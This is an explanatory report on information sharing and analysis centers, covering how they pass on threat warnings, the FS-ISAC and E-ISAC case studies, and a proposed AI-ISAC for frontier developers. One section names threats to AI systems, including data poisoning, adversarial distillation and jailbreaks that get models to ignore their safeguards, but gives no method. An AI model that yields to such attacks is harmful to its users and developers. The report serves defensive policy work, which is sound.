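# Information sharing and analysis centers for AI security threats

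## What an information sharing and analysis center does

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership organization that collects, checks and shares threat information within a sector. Most of its members compete with one another. When a bank finds an intruder's program on its machines, for example, it sends the details to the center. The center's analysts check the details, remove anything that would identify the bank, and pass them on to the other banks, which search their own machines for the program. The US government proposed the model in 1998, and the finance and electricity industries have run such centers for more than two decades.

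Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have recently begun to copy the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) model. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a nonprofit that large AI developers fund, signed a confidential sharing agreement in March 2025. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI (AI-ISAC). Both efforts rest on the premise that a company under attack should tell its rivals. That premise needs some defending, since these companies compete for the same customers and staff.

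### Why tell a rival

Companies in one industry often face the same attackers, who use the same methods against the same kinds of systems, according to *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2016). A malicious email that fails at one company on Monday may well reach another on Tuesday. If the first company warns the second, the second can block the email before anyone opens it.

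In a hypothetical example, six firms face the same attack, and each has an independent 20% chance of noticing it. The chance that all six miss it is 0.8^6, or about 26%, so the chance that at least one notices is about 74%. If any firm that notices tells the others in time, each firm's chance of a warning rises from 20% to 74% without anyone buying a better detector.

That result depends heavily on the firms detecting attacks independently. Suppose all six rent the same detection product, that it misses half of all attacks, and that each firm has a 40% chance of catching an attack from the other half. Each firm still notices 20% of attacks, but the chance that at least one firm notices falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^6), or about 48%. If all six always catch or miss the same attacks, pooling adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. Firms in one industry tend to buy similar tools and hire from the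 same pool of people, so 74% is optimistic. The number of firms also matters, because three independent firms would reach only 49%, and there are not many frontier AI developers.

The sender can also benefit from sharing. In one of the guide's scenarios, a company posts a sample of malicious software that it cannot fully analyze. Another member with better analysts works out which servers the attacker uses and shares the findings with everyone, including the sender. In another scenario, a retailer shares nothing. Thieves take millions of card numbers over several weeks, the card companies discover the theft before the retailer does, and the retailer never explains how the thieves got in. In the following weeks, attackers breach several other retailers using the same method. Johnson and colleagues wrote these scenarios to encourage sharing, so they illustrate how sharing can help but don't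 measure how often it does.

### The path of one warning

Suppose an employee of a member company opens a malicious email attachment, which installs a program that contacts a server the attacker controls. The company's security team notices the odd traffic and now has several threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack that others can look for: the sender's address, the server's network address, and the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The team may also be able to describe the attacker's habits, such as a preference for a certain tool or a usual order of steps. Habits are harder to search for than a hash, but they are also harder for the attacker to change than a server address, which he can replace in minutes.

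The team removes sensitive information from its data before submitting it. Johnson and colleagues advise companies to send the addresses of the attacker's servers but remove those of their own machines, along with anything that reveals the layout of the internal network or the security products in use. The team should extract only the part of the recorded network traffic that concerns the incident, and black out personal information. File hashes and port numbers contain almost no personal information. If the team replaces addresses, it has to use the same replacement for a given address throughout the file, because a new random one each time would destroy the pattern that an analyst needs to see.

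The submission then goes to the center, which can withhold the sender's name. Anonymity makes companies more willing to share because it lowers the risk to their reputation, but it also makes the warning less useful. Recipients trust an unknown source less, and they cannot tell whether two anonymous reports come from two victims or from one victim reporting twice. A center that knows who sent each report can tell them which is the case without naming anyone, which is one practical reason to have a center rather than just a mailing list.

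The center's staff then analyze the report. They compare it with what other members have sent, correct errors, and add context about what the server does, how long the indicator is likely to stay valid, and which kinds of company the attacker seems to prefer. Sometimes they find that separate incidents belong to one campaign. They then distribute the warning through a web portal, by email or as a machine-readable feed, with a label that limits how widely it may be shared.

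A member that receives the warning checks where it came from and decides how to respond. It can block the server's address at its firewall and search old logs for the address to find out whether the attacker has already been inside. Some companies will block the address at once and accept that they occasionally stop harmless traffic. Others, for whom an interruption is expensive, will only monitor it. A recipient that finds a second server belonging to the same attacker can report that one in turn. The weak point is the sending, since many organizations, as Johnson and colleagues note, only use indicators from others and never produce any.

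### Labels and machine formats

The label comes from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of color labels that senders use to specify how widely recipients may share information. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) published the first formal version in 2016 and version 2.0 in August 2022. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adopted version 2.0 that November. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains what each label permits, including for members of an ISAC.

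| Label | Who may receive the information | Effect inside an ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | Members may not pass it on |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organization | The center's management needs the sender's permission before it tells members |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organization and its clients, if they need to know | Management may tell members if the sender addressed the center; one member may not tell another |
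| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Members may tell one another and peers in the same community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | No limit |

Several of the finer rules matter to competitors. Two companies that have both received a warning may discuss it, whatever its color. A company that holds an AMBER+STRICT warning may use it to protect outsiders as long as it does not show them the warning, so a cloud provider could block an address on its customers' behalf without telling them. GREEN allows wider sharing than it appears to, because recipients may assume that the "community" includes everyone who works in cyber defense unless the sender defines it. Anything a speaker leaves unlabeled in conversation counts as CLEAR.

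Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must get the source's explicit permission. The protocol sets no penalty for breaking this rule, and CISA states that TLP is not legally binding. TLP does not override any law, including the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects companies that share threat indicators. A center that wants enforceable secrecy has to write it into its membership contract.

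Besides labels to guide people, centers need formats that software can process, because an analyst who copies addresses from an email into a firewall is slow and makes mistakes. Centers mainly use two standards. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a language for describing threats that both people and machines can understand, according to *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)* by OASIS, an industry standards body. A STIX record can hold a file hash or a suspect domain, along with the attacker's known tactics. Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII) carries these records between organizations over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that web browsers use. Both began as specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security, and OASIS approved version 2.1 of each on June 10, 2021 (OASIS, 2021).

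*TAXII Version 2.1* (Jordan and Varner, 2021) specifies how a producer hosts a "collection" of records that other organizations' software requests. It reserves the terms for "channels", which would push records to many recipients at once, but leaves that service to a later version. Under version 2.1, a member therefore learns of a new record when its software next requests records from the collection.

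### Who pays for the warning

Formats make sharing easier, but the sender still spends staff time, risks embarrassment, and may reveal how its defenses work. In a second example, again with invented figures, one of six firms has a warning worth 1 to each of the other five, but it would lose 3 by sharing it. The group as a whole would gain 5 − 3 = 2, even though the sender would be worse off.

If all six firms take turns and everybody shares, each gives up 3, receives 5 and ends up 2 ahead. But a firm that stays silent while the rest share does better, because it receives 5 and gives up nothing. The firms that still share then receive only 4 each and end up 1 ahead. If a second firm goes silent, the remaining firms break even, and if a third does, they lose. The arrangement can therefore collapse even though every member prefers it to having none.

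Economists modeled this problem soon after the first centers opened. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) showed that firms that share information can reach a given level of security for less money. Without some further incentive, however, each firm will try to free-ride on the others' security spending and withhold its own information, and the group will invest too little. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) modeled sharing between competitors and found that sharing and security spending reinforce each other, and that sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are closer substitutes. The two papers differ on whether sharing makes firms spend less, and because both are theoretical, neither settles what real firms do.

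A center can reduce the sender's loss of 3 by allowing anonymous submission and using automatic formats, and it can offset part of the loss by sending back good analysis. If it stops sending warnings to members who never contribute, a firm gains 2 by sharing and 0 by not sharing, so sharing becomes the better choice. Such a rule is awkward to enforce, because a silent member may have seen no attacks.

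### A voluntary model from the start

The US government encouraged information sharing but did not require it. In The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), known as PDD-63, President Clinton told officials to consult the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks, power companies and telephone networks, and to "strongly encourage" them to create a center. The directive envisioned one center for the whole private sector. Industry would decide its design and functions, and the government would help start it. Instead, separate centers emerged for different sectors, including the finance industry's FS-ISAC.

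The directive held up the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, as the model. An ISAC based on it would have deep technical expertise, keep baseline statistics, and stay out of both regulation and law enforcement, so companies would have less reason to fear that warning the center would lead to a penalty. The White House also ordered studies of the obstacles it expected: liability for participating companies, existing legal barriers to sharing, and the protection of trade secrets.

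President Obama's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) promoted a broader category than ISACs, "information sharing and analysis organizations" (ISAOs), which may form around a sector, a region or "any other affinity", including a response to one particular threat. They may be for-profit or nonprofit, and may mix public and private members. A separate standards organization was to draw up voluntary guidelines for them. The White House explained at the time that existing ISACs could count as ISAOs. Under the order, AI developers can form a recognized kind of sharing body without first persuading anyone that they are a critical infrastructure sector.

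The order also let the Secretary of Homeland Security decide whether such bodies and their members were eligible for security clearances, which matter because some of the government's best warnings are classified. But Johnson and colleagues observe that clearances are expensive and slow to obtain, and that many organizations employ people who cannot hold one because they are not US citizens.

### Publishing, keeping quiet, and the middle path

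A company that discovers an attack can publish what it knows or keep it to itself, and either is simpler than joining a center.

| Choice | What attackers learn | What peers learn | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Which of their tools and methods defenders now recognize | Everything in the publication, no sooner than the attackers | Everything in the publication |
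| Secrecy | Only what they can infer from success or failure | Nothing until the attack reaches them | Nothing unless the harm comes to light |
| Closed sharing | Nothing, if no member leaks | The indicators and analysis that the label allows | Usually nothing, or a cleaned version later |

A published warning reaches everyone who might need it, including small companies that no center has heard of. Publication works well once a fix exists and users have to install it, but closed sharing is better for information that loses its value when the attacker reads it. For example, an attacker who sees his server's address in a public bulletin moves to another server. Some communities even forbid members to look up a suspect domain name during an investigation, because the lookup might alert the attacker.

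Restricted sharing also has drawbacks. Companies outside the group stay exposed, and customers cannot judge how often members are attacked or how well they respond. Each new member makes the group more useful but also makes a leak more likely. A sender can widen access over time by marking a warning AMBER at first, lowering it to GREEN when the investigation ends, and publishing it after everyone has fixed the vulnerability.

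### Sharing, reporting and response

Closed sharing cannot replace a duty to report because it leaves the government out unless members choose to include it. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is continuous, runs in many directions, and usually happens before any particular event forces it. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets defined criteria, and a law usually requires it. In incident response, the affected company's own teams lead the effort to contain the damage and recover from it under time pressure.

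Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to enter a developer's systems. Response means canceling the password and tracing the intruder's steps. Reporting means notifying the authority if the event crosses a legal threshold. Sharing means sending the intruder's network address to other developers so they can check their own logs. If the developer had blocked the intruder before entry, there might be nothing to report, but the address would be just as useful to its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum argues on these grounds that near misses belong in voluntary channels.

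It also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, because companies would then share less. The Forum's own members would bear those duties, so it has an interest in calling for narrow definitions of a reportable incident. Its point about incentives is still sound, and PDD-63 kept ISACs separate from regulators for the same reason. However, an authority that relies on voluntary sharing learns only what companies choose to tell it.

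### What AI developers could warn one another about

Some threats to AI developers are much like those that banks already share information about. One is the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A warning about an attempted theft would contain familiar indicators, such as the intruder's network addresses and the tools used to move very large files. Another threat is a compromised supplier. If several developers use the same software library, cloud service or data contractor, an attacker who gets into that supplier can reach all of them, and the first developer to notice can save the others a lot of trouble by warning them.

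Information about insiders, meaning employees or contractors who abuse their access, is harder to share. The most useful indicator would be a name, but a company that gives rivals a suspect's name risks a lawsuit and may ruin an innocent person. Developers can more safely share the method, including which records the insider copied and which alarm detected the copying.

Other threats are more specific to AI. Adversarial distillation means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, collected in bulk against that company's terms. The signs appear in account behavior, such as many accounts sending similar questions and paying from the same source, so a warning may include customer data. Data poisoning means planting harmful material in the data a model learns from. Developers that collect text from the same public websites may take in the same harmful material, so a list of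 the affected pages would help them all.

Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are the least suited to the traditional way of sharing threat indicators. A file hash is useful only to defenders, but anyone who receives a working jailbreak can use it to attack, and one written for a rival's model may work on the recipient's own. Attackers can also reword a jailbreak endlessly, so checking for exact matches catches little. Reporting one also shows competitors where the sender's product is weak. The Frontier Model Forum nonetheless lists jailbreaks and data poisoning among the vulnerabilities its agreement covers, and unauthorized access to models among the threats.

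The idea of such sharing is older than the agreement. Brundage, Avin and colleagues suggested in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI researchers learn from computer security and consider sharing some sensitive findings only among trusted organizations. Musser, Lohn and colleagues found in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) that AI developers still had no trusted forum for telling one another about attacks.

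## Finance: the FS-ISAC

The US financial sector set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999, a year after PDD-63 called for such a body. People who want an ISAC for another industry often cite it as a model. It is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business associations, and is funded by members, sponsors and partners, its then chief executive told the Senate (Nelson, 2018, *Testimony of Bill Nelson*). The members elect its board (FS-ISAC, *Who we are*).

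By March 2014 the center had grown from under 100 members to over 4,700, according to *Testimony of Doug Johnson* (Johnson, 2014), given by a banking association official who sat on its board. In 2018 Nelson reported about 7,000 members in 44 countries. FS-ISAC's *Year in Review 2025* (2026) reports more than 5,000 firms in 75 countries and does not explain the lower total. Bank mergers may account for some of the difference, and the center may also count members differently now, since it has a separate category for small US institutions that receive only critical notices. Nelson put the staff at over 100 employees and consultants. An outside directory, CyberSecTools' *FS-ISAC*, lists 141, or roughly one for every 35 members.

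Dues depend on a firm's industry and on its assets, revenue or assets under management. The membership page of FS-ISAC sets out nine tiers, without dollar amounts, and what each one buys:

| Tier | Logins for Share, the alert platform | Machine-readable feed | Monthly meeting of security chiefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 (North America only) | 1 or 3 | No | No |
| 6, 5 and 4 | 4, 10 or 25 | For an extra fee | No |
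| 3, 2 and 1 | 50, 75 or 100 | Included | Yes |
| S | Unlimited | Included | Yes |

A small credit union can therefore read the alerts but cannot have its software collect them, even though it probably has the fewest staff to read them.

### Who may see what

FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in effect since 2022, limit membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Security vendors can take part under a separate agreement, but they get no access to Share or to Connect, the members' chat platform. Regulators and supervisors may not enter the channels, except for specifically authorized staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting their own agency's systems. This exclusion is consistent with PDD-63, which called for such a center to stay out of regulation. Central banks and supervisors have their own forum, CERES, which FS-ISAC runs under separate rules.

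FS-ISAC treats unlabeled information as TLP:AMBER, so recipients may share it only within their own organization and with contractors who need it. This is stricter than CISA's guidance, which lets anyone repeat an unlabeled remark from a conversation. FS-ISAC passes a member's information to government partners only with that member's explicit permission, and even then it withholds the member's name. Firms that leave FS-ISAC must still follow the labels on information they received. Unlike TLP by itself, these rules are contractually binding because the membership agreement incorporates them, and disputes go to binding arbitration.

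A member can submit a report through Share, by email or directly to the center's analysts. Software checks who sent it, extracts the threat indicators and compares them with earlier reports and commercial databases. An analyst then assesses the report, and the center sends members an alert that omits the sender's name unless the sender has agreed to be named. The center itself ordinarily knows who sent the report. On calls, chats and email lists, people generally know who is speaking and can ask follow-up questions. A firm can therefore report an embarrassing break-in without being named to other members, and still use these channels to ask for advice on a tool.

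Under the rules, publicly available information also doesn't count as a contribution unless the member can tie it to something that happened at its own firm. This keeps members from padding their record with news articles. The record matters because FS-ISAC considers a person's sharing activity when deciding who may join the regional committees that set its threat levels, which is a modest reward for members who contribute.

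### Smaller circles and exercises

Few people will describe a break-in candidly to 5,000 firms, so FS-ISAC divides its members into groups that Nelson calls circles of trust. Some are for people in the same job, such as security chiefs or payments staff, and others are for similar institutions. By 2016 there were a couple of dozen such groups, each needing the board's approval, according to American Banker's *A Glimmer of Hope for Cyberthreat Data Sharing*. The largest in 2018 was a council of community banks and credit unions with thousands of members.

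The circles also partly solve a problem of relevance. Jason Witty, then head of information security at U.S. Bank, told American Banker that the center's daily output would fill four reams of paper, or about 2,000 sheets, if printed. He also complained of delays and of alerts that lacked the context needed to judge their importance. A firm in a circle of its peers at least knows that the other members run similar systems.

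FS-ISAC has run exercises since 2010. In its CAPS exercise, a firm's response team works through a simulated attack from its own offices for a few hours a day, then compares its answers with anonymous answers from other firms. FS-ISAC has advertised the exercise to regulated deposit-taking institutions at $175 each. The Hamilton Series, which began in 2014 with the US Treasury, includes regulators and law enforcement, so officials who are barred from the daily channels can rehearse with the banks.

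In 2015, participants in one of those rehearsals came up with Sheltered Harbor, a scheme for cases in which warnings fail and an attack disables a bank. Firms store customer account data in a common format so that another institution can give the bank's customers access to their accounts. By April 2018, the scheme's members held more than 69% of US retail deposit accounts, according to Nelson.

### The attacks on US banks, 2012–2013

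In September 2012 a group calling itself the Cyber Fighters of Izz ad-Din al-Qassam began to knock US bank websites offline with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers send a site so much traffic that real customers cannot get through. *Operation Ababil*, by Radware, a company that sells DDoS defenses, dates the first attacks to September 18, against Bank of America and the New York Stock Exchange. Chase was hit the next day, then Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and PNC on September 25, 26 and 27, and Capital One and SunTrust on October 9 and 10. Financial Services Roundtable's *Cyber Attacks* (2012) reports that 14 large institutions had suffered attacks or threats one month into the campaign.

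The campaign ran, with pauses, into mid-2013. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians who worked for companies acting on behalf of the Iranian government. In *Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch Delivers Remarks*, Lynch announced that prosecutors had counted 46 targeted institutions and 176 days of attacks, some as early as late 2011. The attackers took no customer data. The banks spent tens of millions of dollars on remediation, according to the Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*.

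The attack traffic at the first banks far exceeded what most defenses could absorb. The law firm Alston & Bird (2013) noted that it peaked at 65 gigabits per second at some of them, at a time when a mid-size business might handle one. CircleID's *The Recent DDoS Attacks on Banks* (2012) put the peaks at 60 to 150 gigabits per second and traced them to only 2,000 to 3,000 machines. These were hijacked business servers with fast connections, whereas earlier attackers had needed tens of thousands of home computers. On those figures, each server sent between 20 and 75 megabits per second.

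Information about the attack was unusually easy to share because it came from so few servers, and they did not disguise their addresses. One bank could use its log to give the next a list of a few thousand machines to block. But the banks hardly used this advantage at first. An observer quoted by SC Media said they "weren't talking and they got hit hard". They began to exchange server and network addresses only after that. American Banker's *Security Incidents Forge A Band of Brothers* reports that they also held calls to tell one another which defenses they had tried and what had failed. Nelson told the magazine that these calls stayed small because nobody gets anything done with 400 or 500 people on the line.

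SecurityWeek's *Brobot*, a contributed column named after the attackers' network of servers, is the most detailed account of how the sharing went wrong. Early reports listed machines that were not attacking anyone, which made some recipients trust later reports less. Most information was sent by email, often as a PDF, and went unread until someone was at a desk. Some groups shared details on condition that nobody act on them. FS-ISAC was one of several coordinating bodies, alongside private groups formed to respond to the attacks, so it was not solely responsible for the successes or failures.

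The later targets had advance warning. According to Cisco (2012), FS-ISAC raised its threat level to High on September 19, six days before the attack on Wells Fargo and almost three weeks before the one on Capital One. The SecurityWeek column describes some banks as ill-prepared that autumn despite advance warning. Such warning helps little if a bank cannot buy more capacity or better filters in time.

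Banks were faring better by winter. American Banker reported that large banks in the sharing group had completely repelled an attack in late November. Keynote Systems, a company that monitored bank websites, recorded 94.86% reliability during the first phase of attacks and 97.21% during the second, in the week ending January 13, 2013, so the failure rate fell by almost half. The SecurityWeek columnist calls these numbers "empirical proof" that preparation based on shared intelligence worked.

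The two figures prove less than that, because one is an average over a whole phase and the other covers a single week. Banks had also spent the autumn learning from their own outages and strengthening their defenses, which would have helped even if they had shared nothing with rivals. A fair test would take banks first attacked in 2013 and compare those inside the sharing circles with those outside. The column asserts that insiders coped much better but gives no figures. It also concedes that the attacks were getting harder to stop for some firms, "especially the newer targets".

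Other accounts from 2013 are gloomier. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Attacks On Banks More Serious Than Public Realizes* (2013) reported that the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said in May that banks and their providers "have had trouble keeping up". Radware's *Attacks on Large US Bank During Operation Ababil* (2013) describes a bank that suffered interruptions for more than five months from October 2012. Its internet provider could filter out the crude floods, which peaked at 16 gigabits per second. According to Radware's full report, the traffic that took the bank down each time imitated customers loading web pages. Some of the attacking programs followed redirects and accepted cookies as a browser does, and one passed a test meant to tell browsers from machines. Radware was advertising its own product, which it credits with ending the trouble. Still, the case fits the rest of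 the evidence that lists of addresses helped against the simple floods and that the attackers then moved to methods a list could not stop.

The episode gave the sector a reason to automate. FS-ISAC and the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which settles US securities trades, developed software called Soltra to turn alerts into STIX and TAXII records. In 2016 Witty knew of no bank that let such an alert trigger a block without human approval. Blocking based on a false report can cut off real customers, so faster alerts were of limited use until banks trusted the source.

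### The largest banks' own group

In 2016, eight banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, took the idea of a small group further by creating the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center (FSARC) as a subsidiary of FS-ISAC. Eight more institutions soon joined, including operators of essential market infrastructure. FSARC later became the Analysis and Resilience Center.

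FSARC's job, unlike its parent's, was to identify the processes and technologies whose failure could bring down the US financial system, and to plan for their loss. Its members would also work with homeland security, intelligence and defense agencies on early warnings of attacks on them, and with law enforcement to disrupt the attackers. Much of this work would be useless to a credit union, and a good deal of it is too sensitive to share with thousands of members. The center's chief of staff told American Banker that member firms wanted to work together "more intensely" and to collaborate more with government.

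The sixteen firms, which include the country's biggest banks, are about 0.2% of FS-ISAC's roughly 7,000 members. They wanted their own body, which suggests that the best-informed members of a large ISAC will share only so much with it. They probably also wanted it because the failure of one of them could pull down the others. The group stayed within FS-ISAC, so its findings could in principle reach smaller banks, but Nelson's testimony does not cover how often they did. A sharing body for frontier AI developers would have roughly as many members as FSARC and far fewer than FS-ISAC, so it might start with the closeness that the big banks had to create, but without a broad view of attacks on smaller firms.

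### FS-ISAC's work on AI

FS-ISAC treats AI mainly as a tool that banks use and that criminals may use against them. Members write guidance through its Artificial Intelligence Risk Working Group, and one of the group's teams contributed to the more than 20 papers that FS-ISAC's working groups published in 2025. Another paper from that year covered using AI in cyber defense. Members who spoke to the new chief executive, Valerie Abend, asked for more on future AI risks, but they ranked the risk from critical technology suppliers first.

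Abend presented a new strategy at the center's spring summit in March 2026. Its four priorities are supply chains, geopolitical shifts, fraud, and emerging technologies such as AI and post-quantum cryptography (FS-ISAC, 2025; the press release's printed date is a year too early). These are plans and guidance, and neither the strategy nor the 2025 review reports how many alerts were about attacks that used AI.

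The 2025 review's most useful example for AI developers is about hiring fraud. Two FS-ISAC reports on North Koreans who fraudulently apply for remote technology jobs helped one member spot an applicant who had applied for 12 developer and engineering posts. An impostor hired as an engineer at an AI developer could gain access to model weights.

### Is it the model to copy?

Finance has several advantages that other industries lack. Regulators require banks to run a security program, test their defenses and oversee their suppliers, so a member that receives a warning usually has someone who can act on it. Banks owe one another money every day and use common payment systems, so an outage at one bank can affect its rivals the same day. They also face the same thieves and, as Witty put it, "We don't compete on safety and soundness."

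Like banks, AI developers share some attackers and suppliers, but they depend on one another less. When a developer's model goes offline, its rivals are not left with unpaid debts and may well gain customers. Some developers also compete on safety, at least in their advertising, so admitting a weakness harms them more than it harms a bank. AI developers could copy FS-ISAC's rules fairly easily, and the anonymity, the AMBER default and the exclusion of regulators would all suit them. But these rules would not create the daily dependence that gives banks a reason to help a competitor.

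It is uncertain how well the model works in finance. Skeptics suspect that a few large members supply most of the content while thousands only read it. This would fit the incentives to free-ride, and the notification-only plan is designed to let small institutions receive information without contributing any. But nobody has published the figures that would settle the question. FS-ISAC's 2025 review reports about 5,000 attendees at in-person events and 68,000 at virtual ones, and quotes grateful members. Nelson reported that discussion and participation in the community banks' council rose 24% in 2017, but he gave no starting number or breakdown by member. In the same testimony, he told senators there was little need for more cybersecurity regulation, so he had a reason to present voluntary cooperation favorably.

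FS-ISAC very likely has the data, since its software identifies the sender of each submission and its committees consider applicants' sharing records. It would be enough to publish, each year, the share of members that submitted anything and the share of submissions that came from the ten most active firms. Neither figure would reveal who had been attacked.

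## Electricity: the E-ISAC

The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) does for North American power companies roughly what FS-ISAC does for banks, but it belongs to a nonprofit that can penalize those companies, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid in the continental United States, Canada and part of Mexico. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and Canadian authorities oversee it. NERC has run the E-ISAC since 1999, although PDD-63 had called for a center that stayed out of regulation.

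The E-ISAC serves more than 1,900 member and partner organizations, and its members account for over 85% of North America's electricity meters, according to its chief executive's testimony to a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Michael Ball*, 2025). In its *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), the E-ISAC asks members to report phishing and unexplained logins, as well as drones over a substation, cut wires and gunfire damage. When Ball testified, physical attacks had cut off power to customers in North America, but no cyberattack was known to have done so.

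Members can submit a report through a portal, with or without their name, by email, or by phoning a watch desk that is open at all hours. Analysts then process the report much as FS-ISAC's do. In one recent exchange, the E-ISAC circulated the false identities that North Korean impostors use to apply for remote technology jobs, and members replied that they had received applications under the same identities. Because the people were invented, naming them carried little of the usual legal risk.

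### The wall inside NERC

If an intruder breaks into a utility through a computer that the utility failed to patch, an honest account of the break-in may also be evidence of a violation, because NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover patching. A utility that expects NERC's enforcement staff to read the account will probably leave out the missing patch or send nothing.

NERC's code of conduct bars E-ISAC staff from passing on information about possible violations and bars the staff who monitor compliance from trying to obtain it from the center, NERC told Utility Dive. The two groups are separate, and a firewall divides their networks. Tom Alrich, a security consultant, told the same outlet that NERC "built a literal wall" through its Washington office. The center also needs a member's explicit consent before it discloses confidential information or anything that identifies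 the member.

Ball testified that trends the center observes can still inform improvements to the mandatory standards. NERC has also had to reassure FERC that the center keeps members' information confidential when it helps with standards, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing*. A utility that reports a break-in may therefore contribute to a stricter rule that it must later follow. This prospect deters reporting much less than a fine would, and the burden of the rule falls on all utilities.

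Utilities do not entirely trust the separation. In June 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a voluntary successor to a commission created by Congress, reported that in-house lawyers sometimes advise electricity companies against sharing certain information with the center. The lawyers worry about liability, which may include enforcement actions. NERC replied that its process had worked "effectively and without fail". Alrich considered the concerns overblown but noted that the separation had not reassured the lawyers.

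NERC may be right that its enforcement staff don't see what companies report to the E-ISAC, and lawyers may still be right to advise clients against reporting. A lawyer weighs a small chance of a penalty for the client against a benefit that goes mostly to other companies, so sending a report may not be justified even if none has ever reached enforcement staff. The harm is also hard to measure, because the E-ISAC has no record of the reports that lawyers stop.

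Some critics want to move the E-ISAC out of NERC. One, identified as Miller in E&E News' *Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise*, thought the center was great at what it does but could be "much, much more" if it left. Ron Fabela of the security firm Xona Systems suggested CISA as a host, though he cautioned that federal agencies lag behind the private sector in this work. The commission concluded that the center would probably lose key funding and relationships if it were removed from NERC, and called the problem "an obstacle without an obvious solution".

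The E-ISAC is also affiliated with a regulator, NERC, which issues security alerts and, for some of them, can require companies to report their progress on the recommended fixes. Past alerts covered the compromise of SolarWinds, a software supplier, and a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. FS-ISAC can warn banks about such a flaw but has no comparable power to require progress reports from them.

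An information center can operate inside a regulator if the rules bind the regulator's inspectors as well as the center's own staff. The evidence is the E-ISAC's wide membership and NERC's own statement that the process has not failed. This is weaker evidence that members report candidly, since a company can join, read everything and still not report its worst incidents. Anyone choosing a host for an AI-ISAC would face the same difficulty.

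### What utilities must report

The E-ISAC reminds members in its guide that voluntary sharing does not relieve a utility of its reporting duties. The two duties that matter most for attacks come from NERC's standard CIP-008, which covers cyber incidents at certain important grid systems, and the US Department of Energy's form OE-417, which covers electrical emergencies more broadly. The deadlines below come from version 6 of CIP-008 and from the OE-417 form.

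| | Voluntary sharing | CIP-008 | OE-417 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Anything suspicious | A compromise of covered systems, or an attempt at one | Listed emergencies, including attacks and large outages from other causes |
| Who receives it | E-ISAC | E-ISAC and, for US companies, CISA | Department of Energy |
| Deadline | None | One hour after the company determines that a compromise is reportable; the end of the next day for an attempt | One hour for the gravest events, longer for others |
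| May the company stay anonymous? | Yes, toward other members | No | No |

The E-ISAC therefore receives both compulsory and voluntary reports. It remains separate from NERC's compliance staff, because they can check a utility's own records to see whether it reported on time, without asking the center. But receiving both kinds of report makes that separation harder to explain to cautious lawyers.

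The two compulsory channels also miss many incidents. A phishing email that reaches only a utility's business network usually falls outside CIP-008, and small local distributors may own no systems that the standard covers. Utilities and distributors can still report these incidents voluntarily. A company with a serious incident, however, may have to file separate reports with several bodies while it is trying to restore power.

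In 2022, Congress also ordered CISA to write reporting rules for critical infrastructure generally. NERC and its six regional bodies sent CISA comments based on their experience of enforcing mandatory reporting while running a voluntary center. Ball later told the subcommittee that harmonized reporting requirements would help utilities and government protect infrastructure.

### The attacks on Ukraine's grid

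On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off power at three Ukrainian utilities. According to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), this was the first publicly acknowledged outage caused by a cyberattack, and the operation began at least six months earlier. The attackers gained remote access to engineering workstations and operated the controls manually, without malware designed for industrial systems (Slowik, 2018).

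The months before the outage matter most for information sharing. There was no blackout to report yet, and a list of known malicious files would not have caught someone operating legitimate controls. Another utility would have needed to know the attackers' methods, such as how they got in and what they did next.

The E-ISAC and SANS, a security training company, published *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) on March 18, twelve weeks after the outage. They released it as TLP:WHITE, now called TLP:CLEAR, so anyone could read it. The report sets out lessons and possible defenses. It is based on public information, including details that a US government team for industrial control systems had released in late February, according to Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack* (2016).

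A second attack hit a substation of Ukrenergo, another Ukrainian power company, shortly before midnight on December 17, 2016. The company switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes. This time the attackers used software designed to disrupt a grid and hinder its recovery, the first such program known to the public, according to Slowik. The E-ISAC and SANS published *Analysis of the Malware Reportedly Used in the December 2016 Ukrainian Power System Attack*, dated August 2, 2017, more than seven months after the outage.

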